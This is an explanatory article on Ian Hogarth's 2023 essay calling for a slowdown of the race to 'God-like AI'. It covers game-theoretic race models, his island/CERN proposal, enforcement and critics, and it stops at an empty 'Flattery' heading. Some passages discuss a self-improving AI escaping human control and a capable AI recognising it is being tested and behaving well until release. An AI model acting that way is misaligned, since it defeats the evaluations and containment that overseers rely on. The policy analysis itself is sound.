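# Ian Hogarth's "race to God-like AI": the essay, the island proposal and what followed

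## What Hogarth argued about the race between AI companies

In April 2023, the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by the British technology investor Ian Hogarth. Hogarth argued that a few companies were competing to build an AI far more capable than any human, that they did not know how to do so safely, and that nobody outside them was supervising the attempt. He wanted governments to slow the competition and confine the most dangerous work to an "island", a separate place where researchers would work under supervision. Two months later he was chairing the UK government's new AI taskforce.

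The companies' stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Hogarth explained why this is hard with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in a passage that Longreads reproduces. The United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. Its officials know that a careless request is dangerous, so they require that by-products be non-toxic and not harm fish. The system devises a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

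### Hogarth before the essay

Hogarth studied machine learning at Cambridge before he co-founded Songkick, a live-music start-up, in 2007. He later co-founded the venture capital firm Plural, and from 2018 he and Nathan Benaich wrote the annual State of AI Report. The UK government's press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (June 2023) also lists a visiting professorship at University College London. He had backed more than 50 AI companies. In Time's profile *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he said that spending time with the people building these companies had let him see where the technology was heading before the public could, and that this had made him uncomfortable.

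*AI Nationalism*, a long blog post Hogarth wrote in 2018, had already predicted an AI arms race, but between countries. He expected them to block foreign takeovers and protect their national champions, and thought the race might bring AGI sooner. He used "arms race" mostly as a figure of speech, for a contest in which the value of what competitors create depends partly on their strength relative to one another. Governments were the main actors in the post, although he already thought that seven large technology companies knew more about machine learning than any state did. By 2023 he had put the companies at the centre, and he worried most about a machine that nobody could control.

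### The argument

Al-Sibai's article for Futurism, *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, describes the conversation that prompted Hogarth's essay. A machine-learning researcher told him that AGI could arrive at any time "from now onwards". Hogarth asked whether the researcher shouldn't warn people. The researcher was clearly struggling with the responsibility, but seemed to Hogarth to be carried along by the pace of the field. Hogarth thought of his four-year-old son, and his shock turned to anger that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. He added that other experts thought AGI was ten to fifty years away, or further, and that as an investor he was part of the community he was criticising.

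Hogarth's case starts from what the companies were trying to build. He called it God-like AI because he thought the three letters of "AGI" could not capture "the enormity" of it. Omaar (2023) quoted this passage to a forum of the US Senate. Hogarth used the term to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world around it.

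God-like AI would surpass people and act on its own, whereas the usual definition of AGI requires only that a system equal people at every intellectual task. Hogarth connected the two through self-improvement. He wrote that people had so far remained a necessary part of how AI systems learn, but that at some point somebody would find a way to leave them out, and a system could then improve itself without limit. Such a system might escape human control and understanding, and could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He acknowledged that nobody had built one yet and said it was exceptionally hard to predict when someone would.

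Hogarth also argued that the companies did not know how to reach this goal safely. He cited Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, who had publicly asked on 17 March 2023 whether it was wise to scramble to build large language models into the whole economy when they were so immature and poorly understood. Within days, OpenAI announced that it had connected GPT-4, its newest model, to a large set of outside tools. This is only one case, and Leike was warning about many systems failing together, which is much less severe than extinction. But it does show that a specialist inside a frontier lab doubted that anyone understood the product, and that the lab went ahead anyway.

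Hogarth also argued that the companies answered to no one outside, and that competition made both problems worse. The pressure on each competitor to be less cautious because its rivals might be is usually called race dynamics. A company that could otherwise wait for alignment research to catch up has to consider what its rivals would do in the meantime.

Hogarth's most telling example was Anthropic, in which he was a small shareholder. He credited the company with investing heavily in safety, noting that 42 per cent of its team worked on alignment in 2021, but judged that "ultimately it is locked in the same race" as OpenAI and DeepMind. If he was right, good intentions within one company cannot solve the problem, because even leaders who sincerely fear a disaster must consider what their rivals may do, and each advance they make gives those rivals something to match. The 42 per cent figure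 is limited evidence, since it shows how a young company divided its staff two years before the essay but not how much risk the company would accept to keep up.

Hogarth wrote that he understood why people want to believe in a machine that could solve cancer, climate change and poverty. His younger sister Rosemary, a doctor, had died in 2015 of a brain cancer that had no known cure. But he objected to pursuing such a machine without proper governance.

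### Demands and forecasts

Hogarth wrote that governments should hold hearings and question AI leaders under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI. He said governments should also ask for a complete record of the security problems the labs had found when testing current models, and for evidence that the labs understood how these systems work. He wanted independent experts to attend and cross-examine. He also supported significant regulation and a practical plan to turn the companies into a jointly run public research body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

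Hogarth argued that staff at the labs should put the same questions to their own leaders, and that the leaders should coordinate more closely or even merge their efforts. OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, already contained a "merge and assist" pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI and to help it instead. Hogarth thought it was time to act on this pledge. He also wrote that the leader who guided everyone to a safer path would earn more respect than the one who took the world to the brink.

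He tried to persuade investors mainly by example. He would keep funding start-ups that worked on alignment and safety or built narrowly useful AI, but could no longer invest in companies that added to the race. Al-Sibai reported that he had made little progress with his fellow investors.

Hogarth's forecasts were gloomier than his demands. He expected the race to continue, and he thought it would probably take a major misuse of AI, "a catastrophe", to wake the public and governments. This conflicts with his demands, because a government that acts only after a catastrophe is unlikely to hold hearings before one. He nonetheless insisted that people were not powerless to slow the race down.

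### When rushing pays

Hogarth described the pressure of competition in words, but an invented example with two companies shows when it would work as he feared. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 to either company, coming second is worth nothing, and each company loses D in a disaster, whoever causes it. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 5%. If only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time and the risk is 20%. If both rush, each wins half the time and the risk is 40%.

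A company that rushes against a careful rival can then expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 from winning, less 0.2 × D for the disaster. The other cases work the same way:

| What the company and its rival do | Company's expected result, D = 100 | Company's expected result, D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| Company rushes, rival careful | 52 | 32 |
| Company careful, rival rushes | −12 | −32 |
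| Both rush | −10 | −50 |

At D = 100, rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival is careful, a company gets 52 by rushing and 42.5 by being careful. If the rival rushes, it gets −10 by rushing and −12 by being careful. Both companies can work this out, so both rush and get −10, when each would have got 42.5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when no company is reckless or ill-meaning, which is why Hogarth could praise Anthropic's alignment work and still count the company as part of the problem.

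*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published ten years before the essay, is the standard formal version. In its model, each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

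Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case out of n where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or keep full safety if that value is 1 or more. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% risk of disaster. The risk is 67% with three teams and 80% with five. With two teams, halving e to 0.5 removes the risk.

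Hogarth's call for labs to merge fits this result, and Armstrong and colleagues named mergers as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. However, extra teams can make the outcome safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. His call for disclosure fits less well. In the same model, two teams that can see each other's capabilities run a risk of 67% instead of 50%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front.

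A more recent paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), suggests the opposite about disclosure. In its model, two firms watch each other and continually adjust their speed, whereas in the older model every team chooses once and for all. A firm that can hide its progress has time to build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The newer model is the better guide to the likely effects of the kind of hearings Hogarth wanted, because frontier labs release AI systems one after another and react to each other's releases.

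### When going slowly pays

At D = 200 the trap disappears. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does (37.5 against 32 if the rival is careful, −32 against −50 if it rushes). Only the harm from a disaster has changed, while the prize, the probabilities and the rivalry between the companies are the same as before.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their field, had made this point four months before Hogarth's essay appeared. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) compared several games that people tend to lump together as arms races. In the ordinary one, weapons cost 1 unit and whoever builds more takes the other side's 10, so building is always the better choice. In the "suicide race", everyone loses everything if anybody builds, so building is always the worse choice, even if the other side does it. Grace then set the chance of destruction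 at 50%. Building alone is then worth −1, against 0 if both sides hold back. But holding back while the other side builds is worth −10, against −6 for joining in, so each side does best to copy the other. The same payoffs imply that each side does best to build whatever the other does if the chance of destruction is below 45%, to copy the other between 45% and 90%, and to hold back whatever the other does above 90%.

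The invented example also has a middle range, where D is between 110 and about 163, but there each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival. This is because a second company rushing doubles the risk, from 20% to 40%, whereas in Grace's game a second builder adds no danger to what the first has created. Whether one lab's restraint would encourage restraint in others or give them a chance to get ahead therefore depends partly on the technical question of how much danger each additional racer adds.

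*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, so on those numbers a pause would be in their companies' interest if each could be sure the other would keep to it. The rule assumes that a pause carries no risk and is worth nothing to either side, which a company with investors to satisfy may dispute.

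Grace's second reason for going slowly was that safety work can also help the rival. In one of the essay's examples, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival does no safety work of its own, and full caution reduces a player's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival. Maximum caution is still the best choice in that model, because losing to a fairly safe rival is better than winning unsafely. When Grace made such arguments to friends, they replied that the rival might ignore the research, or might have worse values and make them permanent. Grace conceded that the answer depends on many numbers that nobody knows, and claimed only that the case for speed is far from obvious.

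The labs' visible hurry does not refute this, because people can race even when racing is against their own interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a 2026 post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace compared the labs to cities straining to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether treasure or soldiers are inside.

### Companies that disagree about the danger

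D in these examples is each company's own estimate of the harm a disaster would do, and companies' estimates differ. If one of the two invented companies puts the harm at 100 and the other puts it at 200, the first rushes and the second stays careful. The risk is then 20%, which is lower than if both rushed but four times what it would be if both were careful. The careful company wins one time in ten and suffers the full harm of any disaster its rival causes. Persuading one lab of the danger lowers the risk, but most of the remaining risk then comes from the unpersuaded lab.

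A careful lab may also persuade itself to move faster. Grace, writing in Time in 2023, compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them thinks a sprint might break the ice, but he is sure he would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go anyway. Grace also pointed out that most people have little stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors may care a great deal. The public therefore has less to gain from a win, and more to lose from a disaster, than the companies' own calculations allow for, which is the best argument for Hogarth's view that the decision should not rest with them.

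Fear of a disaster may still not be enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper from 2025, describes conditions in which rivals keep racing however large the catastrophe would be. This can happen in the invented example if a single company that rushes creates the full 40% risk by itself. Once one company rushes, its rival loses 0.4 × D whether or not it rushes too, so rushing is better for the rival by 24 points at any value of D. Both companies can still stay careful at D = 200, but only if each is confident that the other will.

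*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a study of rival states, also finds that the outcome depends on what the players believe about the danger. A moratorium on superintelligence serves each state's own interest once the perceived harm from losing control is high enough, and in some cases the leader would pause while the state behind it would still gamble on catching up. Hogarth's forecast about a catastrophe fits the same pattern, since living through a disaster would raise everyone's estimate of that harm at once. Testimony under oath could raise it earlier and with far less damage, if the labs' records turned out to be as worrying as he suspected.

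## The proposed island for developing dangerous AI under control

Hogarth meant his island as a metaphor, according to *Why Creating an ‘Island’ for God-Like AI Might Not Be the Best Approach* (2023), an anonymous blog post that opposes the idea. Openly available accounts of the essay leave most practical details unsettled, including who would run the island, whether the same work would be illegal elsewhere, and what test a system would have to pass to leave. They are clearer that Hogarth wanted to turn the companies into a public body like CERN.

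Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to do physics none could afford alone. Member governments pay for it roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN does no military work, and its founding convention requires it to publish its results. AI companies that worked this way would have no investors to repay and no product to rush to market, which would remove much of the pressure that worried Hogarth. The duty to publish, however, would be a mistake. Repeating a CERN experiment takes a 27-kilometre tunnel as well as the paper, but a paper on how to train a dangerous AI system might give a well-funded rival most of what it still needed to build one.

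Converting the companies would also be harder than founding CERN. Nobody was building large colliders for profit in 1954, so governments had no owners to buy out. The leading AI companies have shareholders, who would want compensation, and staff, who could leave for a country outside the scheme.

A Forbes reply to the essay, *Should We Create An "Island" For God-Like Artificial Intelligence?*, reports a comparison with drug approval. In the United States, a company needs permission before it tests a new drug on people. It then runs trials in three phases, from a few dozen volunteers to up to several thousand patients. It may sell the drug only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company carries the burden of proof, but it stays private, competes with other companies and does its research in its own laboratories.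 Drug approval is therefore a guide to deciding what might leave the island, and CERN is a guide to who might own it, but neither shows how to stop people from doing the same work elsewhere.

### Deciding which AI belongs there

A law that confines some AI work to an island has to define that work. Hogarth defined God-like AI by what it could do once it existed, and an inspector cannot apply that definition to a half-finished system. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a forum post, explains that regulators have to step in before the harm occurs, as nuclear treaties did by banning concrete precursors. Vague wording is much more dangerous here than in ordinary criminal law, where courts can tolerate it because a mistaken verdict does not end civilisation. The danger is greater still if the only penalty is a fine that arrives afterwards and companies can design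 their systems to fall just outside the definition.

The most convenient precursor is the amount of computation used in training, which a company can estimate before it starts. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, cites an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI. He estimated that GPT-2, an early language model, originally cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. If the cost of a $100 million model fell by the same proportion, an equivalent would cost about $170,000.

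Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which would not affect a limit on computation. GPT-2 was also tiny by current standards. But better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would bring more harmless projects under the law.

In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (a free-market think tank), objects that there is little evidence that more processing power means more danger. The criticism is fair if a threshold is supposed to measure risk, but a threshold can also be used just to pick out the few projects that somebody should inspect. Drug regulators can decide what to inspect more easily, because they cover any new substance that a company wants to sell as a medicine, even if it turns out to be harmless.

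Omaar suggested a body that could help draw the line, a Search for Artificial General Intelligence Institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. Its staff would agree on a definition of AGI, write tests for it and plan whom to alert if anyone built it. An island's inspectors could use those tests. But companies would take part voluntarily, and the tests would detect AGI only after someone had built it, which is too late for a law meant to control where people build it.

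### Stopping the same work elsewhere

The island would need a ban on rival projects, because a second AGI project outside it would start the race again. CERN never needed such a ban, and physics benefited from the competition between laboratories. Fermilab, near Chicago, ran a more powerful collider than CERN's for years, and its physicists discovered the top quark in 1995.

In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a single team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero. If the island's staff believe that one secret rival exists, the risk rises to 50%, as in a two-team race. The zero is too optimistic because the model assumes that a fully careful team cannot fail, which nobody can promise with a superintelligent machine. Even so, the island would lose most of its safety benefit if the ban missed one serious competitor.

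Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, doubted in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that anyone could enforce such a ban. He cited a comparison with nuclear weapons, which require uranium and centrifuges. These are hard to obtain and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many lawful uses. Even for nuclear weapons, he found it unclear how much of the fall from more than 63,000 warheads in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000 now was due to treaties and how much to the expense of making them.

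This argument is strong for small projects but weaker for the largest training runs, which need as much electricity as a town and many thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Falling costs help Thierer's case over time, however, because work that needs a data centre today may later fit into an office. ControlAI also pointed out that more efficient methods would let existing data centres run much stronger systems, and that American companies could move their work abroad.

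Inspectors could deter cheating without catching everyone, if the penalty were large enough. In the earlier example with two companies and D = 100, a company gains 9.5 points by rushing against a careful rival. To deter rushing, the penalty has to exceed 19 points if inspectors catch half of all cheats. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 95 points, which is nearly the whole value of winning.

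Somebody also has to impose the penalty. Broughel called the International Atomic Energy Agency's record mixed, citing Iran and North Korea. By 1992, the agency's inspectors had found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but other governments failed to act on the finding effectively, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Drug regulators rarely face this problem because a drug company has to sell its product openly to make money, while a state that wants AGI for its own use does not have to sell it.

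### Keeping systems in and letting them out

An island has to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It also has to stop the system itself from reaching the outside world. Nuclear weapons laboratories and high-containment biology laboratories are closer models for this than CERN, which welcomes thousands of visiting scientists and loses nothing if somebody copies its data.

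A secure laboratory can bring in talented researchers, advanced hardware and large datasets, as the wartime bomb project at Los Alamos brought in scientists and materials, and control only what goes out. This answers the objection in the anonymous blog post that nobody can develop AGI in isolation because the work needs these resources from the wider community. However, AI companies improve their products by studying how millions of people use them, and a sealed laboratory could not do this.

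Deciding when a system may leave the island is harder still. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or one in a thousand. This is good enough for many drugs, because regulators can withdraw a medicine that proves dangerous. If an AI system completes a million test tasks without a disaster, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 3 in a million. But if the system then carries out a billion tasks in the world, that limit would allow up to about 3,000 disasters, any one of which might be irreversible.

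The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as outside it. Unlike a pill in a drug trial, a capable AI system might recognize that it is being tested and could behave well until its release.

CERN faced a similar safety question when, as Omaar reminded the senators, people feared that its Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN's physicists could reply that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. There is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligent computers, so the island's staff would need to understand how a system works as well as watch how it behaves. Hogarth wanted the companies to demonstrate this same understanding under oath. If the staff never gain it, no powerful system can safely leave the island, and the governments funding the island may doubt that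 it is worth the money.

### Reasons to join

CERN's members joined because they could not afford large colliders alone, but the leading AI companies can afford their own research and expect to profit from it. Drug companies accept regulation because they cannot sell their drugs without approval. Governments could put similar pressure on AI companies by controlling access to national markets or to advanced chips, although this would work only if the governments of the main markets act together.

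States are harder to persuade. Thierer called bans and pauses futile because many countries would never agree to give up algorithmic capabilities while their adversaries were improving theirs. But Roussel and colleagues found that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if it fears losing control of AI enough, so the level of fear and the quality of inspections matter more than any general unwillingness to sign treaties. Sharing the island's results would also help, since a state that gave up its own programme would get something in return.

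### Objections to the whole idea

The anonymous blog post also argues that the island proposal assumes we know the risks, when AGI might be much less dangerous than people fear, or dangerous in other ways. If so, the island would be an expensive mistake. The best answer is that people use containment precisely when they do not yet know how dangerous something is, and can relax it as they learn. But relaxing it would mean shrinking the institution, and the staff and governments behind a large laboratory may be unwilling to do that.

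The post also criticizes the island proposal for treating AGI developers as the only people who understand the risks. This objection concerns whom to appoint, and Hogarth had already asked for independent experts to question the labs. Governments could give such experts a veto over what leaves the island.

Broughel made a broader case against precaution, arguing that delay also harms people. By some estimates, regulation held up golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, for as long as ten years. He compared prevention, meaning rules imposed from above, with resilience, meaning a richer society that can cope with whatever happens. He judged resilience better in four of eight combinations of how dangerous AGI is and how feasible a solution is, and could not say which approach was better in the other four. He concluded that resilience should be the default.

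Counting combinations in this way gives a harmless AGI the same weight as one that could kill everybody. Resilience also requires survivors, and Broughel accepted that society might have only one chance to respond to an existential risk. He still did not prefer prevention in that case, because a ban might restrain careful developers and leave the field to rogue states or terrorists. This too depends on enforcement, because a ban that stops only law-abiding companies would make matters worse. Broughel also accepted that strict controls make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and Hogarth believed God-like AI posed that kind of harm.

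The more difficult objection concerns power. Broughel warned that licensing tends to serve established companies and could cripple open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. He also regarded a global totalitarian regime as itself an existential threat. An island that succeeded would give the people running it sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. CERN's rule of one vote per country works well for dividing a physics budget, but nobody has tried it with a technology that could let one member dominate the rest.

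### Three related designs

Later proposals for dealing with these problems include a Multinational AGI Consortium, a draft agreement among states to prevent superintelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model.

| Design | Who may build the most capable AI | What is illegal | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | One international facility | Advanced AI development anywhere else | The member states |
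| Agreement to prevent superintelligence | Nobody, until it is safe | Very large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Everyone who avoids the danger and keeps today's AI |
| Open global investment | Companies | Whatever breaks government safety rules | Shareholders around the world |

Six months after Hogarth's essay, Miotti and co-authors (2023) proposed the consortium, known as MAGIC, which is the closest of the three to the island. They argued that halting unchecked progress towards AGI requires a monopoly, with all AGI development in a central facility and a moratorium on it elsewhere. Member states would fund the facility and share its benefits, while companies could go on building narrow AI for particular tasks. The ban on rivals settles the question that CERN never had to face. It also makes any failure inside the facility more serious, since a single theft or mistaken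 release would involve the most advanced system in existence. Miotti and co-authors did not try to show that a moratorium was politically feasible or to work out the laws that would enforce it, which are the hardest parts of the plan.

The draft agreement does without the facility. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in any training run, and inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. States would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. For example, a method for training a large model on thousands of scattered home computers could help developers evade the inspectors, even if the method itself harmed nobody. Because no dangerous system would be under construction, there would be nothing to steal, no need for an exit test and no director with a monopoly.

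In exchange, governments would have to police ideas as well as machines, even though a scientist can pursue an idea with very little equipment. Researchers would also have nowhere to legally study the most dangerous systems directly, which could delay the knowledge needed to end the ban safely. The drafters believed that their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but that further AI progress could weaken it. They acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

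Bostrom's model builds on existing companies. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarised it as development within corporations that distribute their shares widely and securely. The companies would have stronger corporate governance and operate within a government framework for responsible development, supplemented by international agreements. Mowshowitz noted that the corporations were in place but was sceptical about most of the rest. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom he quoted, joked that Bostrom had reinvented capitalism with the rule of law and light regulation.

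Behind the joke is a real advantage of Bostrom's model: nobody has to buy out the companies or persuade every state to close its laboratories. Foreign investors who own part of the leading company also have less to lose if it wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this means lower enmity (e). Reducing e from 1 to 0.75 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 33% with two teams, but only from 80% to 73% with five. Bostrom's model therefore helps most when there are few competitors, but unlike the island, it does not by itself reduce their number.

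## Objections to the words "God-like" and "race"

Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things* (2023) that Hogarth's essay made the cover of the Financial Times and was briefly the top story on its website. He expected his own readers, who followed AI risk closely, to find little new in it. But *FT We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the essay for getting a lot right and called its ending moving.

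The general press was also welcoming. Longreads, which recommends long articles, called the essay "insightful — but also terrifying". In tweets collected by the recommendation site upcarta, Rainer Kattel, who studies innovation at University College London, found the case for a "CERN for AI" very convincing. Matt Clifford, who that year chaired the UK government's new research agency and advised the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called Hogarth one of the wisest people he knew in another of the collected tweets.

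Asterisk's *Why Worry?* (June 2023) described a "vibe shift", citing essays in the Financial Times and the New Yorker. In January the magazine's editors had expected to spend most of their AI issue persuading readers to take the danger seriously, but by June they were also answering a backlash.

### Replies to Hogarth himself

Few critics answered Hogarth directly, and the Forbes reply dealt mainly with his island proposal. *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on a personal blog, focuses more on his wording. Its author, who had invested in one AI start-up, wrote it shortly after reading the essay and published it about two years later.

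The blogger thought that anyone who seriously used the word "God-like" wanted an emotional debate. The blogger predicted that sincere believers would refuse to discuss a plan to build a god, and that people drawn to conspiracy theories would turn the discussion into a witch-hunt. The blogger offered no evidence for this, and religious leaders have joined the discussion. The Vatican published a long document on AI in 2025. The word can also mislead people by making the technology sound good, because many people associate God with wisdom and love, and Hogarth meant neither.

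Mowshowitz explained why someone might still choose "God-like". When people hear "AGI", he wrote, they imagine a digital human with a few modest advantages, so they don't worry. "Superintelligence" works better, but it leaves them unsure how far above human level the AI would be.

The blogger's other objection was that if the public comes to believe in invisible powers inside machines, people who cause harm can blame the machine. In Russell's story about making the oceans less acidic, somebody has to connect the AI to machinery that can make chemicals, and that person is responsible for what follows. The blogger compared this to debates about whom a driverless car should hit, which turn attention away from the carmaker's duty to hit nobody. This is a good reason to keep the law focused on people, but it helps less in Russell's story, where nobody survives to hold a trial. Hogarth's proposal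 to question AI leaders under oath would have made them answer for their decisions before any such disaster.

### Exaggeration

The other critics in this section objected to a general way of talking about AI and did not name Hogarth. The most careful case that such talk exaggerates was Matt O'Shaughnessy's *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. O'Shaughnessy argued that the sense of urgency came from extending one recent trend, in which more data and computing power had produced better AI. Trends in machine learning often end, and this one might too if developers ran out of good text to train on or investors tired of the cost. The systems of 2023 also invented basic facts and coped badly with unfamiliar events, and many computer scientists thought that only a fundamental breakthrough would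 make them reliable.

Hogarth had relied on that trend. According to the blogger, the essay reported that the computation used to train AI models had grown 100-million-fold in ten years, doubling about every four and a half months. O'Shaughnessy was right that this could not simply continue. If a training run cost $100 million in 2023, another ten years of that growth at the same price per operation would bring the cost to $10 quadrillion, roughly a hundred times the world's annual output. Progress would have to come from cheaper chips and better methods as well as larger budgets. The Asterisk editors accepted that trends break, but thought extending them was still the most reliable way to predict technology.

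Others were blunter. In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*, Andrew Orlowski (2023) called fear of killer AI "a bit like QAnon for posh people", referring to the American conspiracy theory. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, warned of science fiction presented as science. Their article, *No need to wait for the future*, also stated flatly that AI was not on a path towards intelligent machines.

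The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, was still making this case in 2025. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cited scholars who argued that large models cannot create anything and only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made.

### The same charge at the end of 2026

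On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). This contradicts the claim that such systems can only remix human work. If "remix" is stretched to include a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years, the word no longer describes a limit on what these systems can do.

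O'Shaughnessy argued that the credit for supposed AI discoveries belonged to the scientists who had recast old problems in a form that suited the machine. That argument is now only partly true. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) also quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The complaint about reliability has held up better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its staff on any task, although two versions of Claude matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also chose their own output over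 better work by people.

A computer can check every step of a proof but not of a research report, so a model can make many attempts at a proof and discard the failures. The AI Now Institute complained in 2025 that FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, tested only the ability to answer clear, closed questions. Models scored 94% on it by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Epoch AI's results suggest that the complaint was fair despite the large rise in scores.

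The blogger quoted Hogarth's description of AGI as a system capable of "generating new scientific knowledge and performing any task humans can". By the end of 2026, AI had generated new scientific knowledge but still could not perform every task humans can. God-like AI remained a forecast, though a much more reasonable one than most of the 2023 critics had allowed, and those who had ruled out the whole path to it were wrong.

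Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan fall between the two camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this view, "God-like" is misleading mainly about speed, since even a highly capable system changes little in medicine until hospitals change how they work.

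This argument is strong for AI that companies sell to ordinary customers, but weaker for AI that does AI research, because developers can adopt that in their own laboratories without waiting for anyone else. Kapoor and co-authors take this possibility seriously, without assuming that it would end in superintelligence. Hogarth most feared a system that improved itself, so the disagreement is largely about how far that process could go.

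### Inevitability

James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, argued that repeated predictions of superintelligence make it seem inevitable. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. The predicted date stays about twenty years away, which is close enough to attract investment but too distant for anyone to be held accountable for the prediction. Investors then fund AGI because it seems near, and researchers follow the money, leaving other kinds of AI with less funding and fewer researchers. The forecast comes to look accurate because investors have funded the work to make it come true.

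Angela Müller and Spielkamp work at AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), they argued that a government that takes AGI as given will ask only how to make it safe, when it could also treat AGI as one possible outcome to encourage or prevent. The AI Now Institute added that governments have an excuse to do nothing if one company's failure only means that another will succeed.

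Hogarth gave these critics some grounds for their objection when he wrote that "at some point, someone" would create a self-improving AI. But his practical proposals make sense only if people can still choose. A doctor can say that a disease will kill an untreated patient without calling the death inevitable. The blogger was more fatalistic than Hogarth, writing that if AGI can be developed, it will be.

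### Flattery

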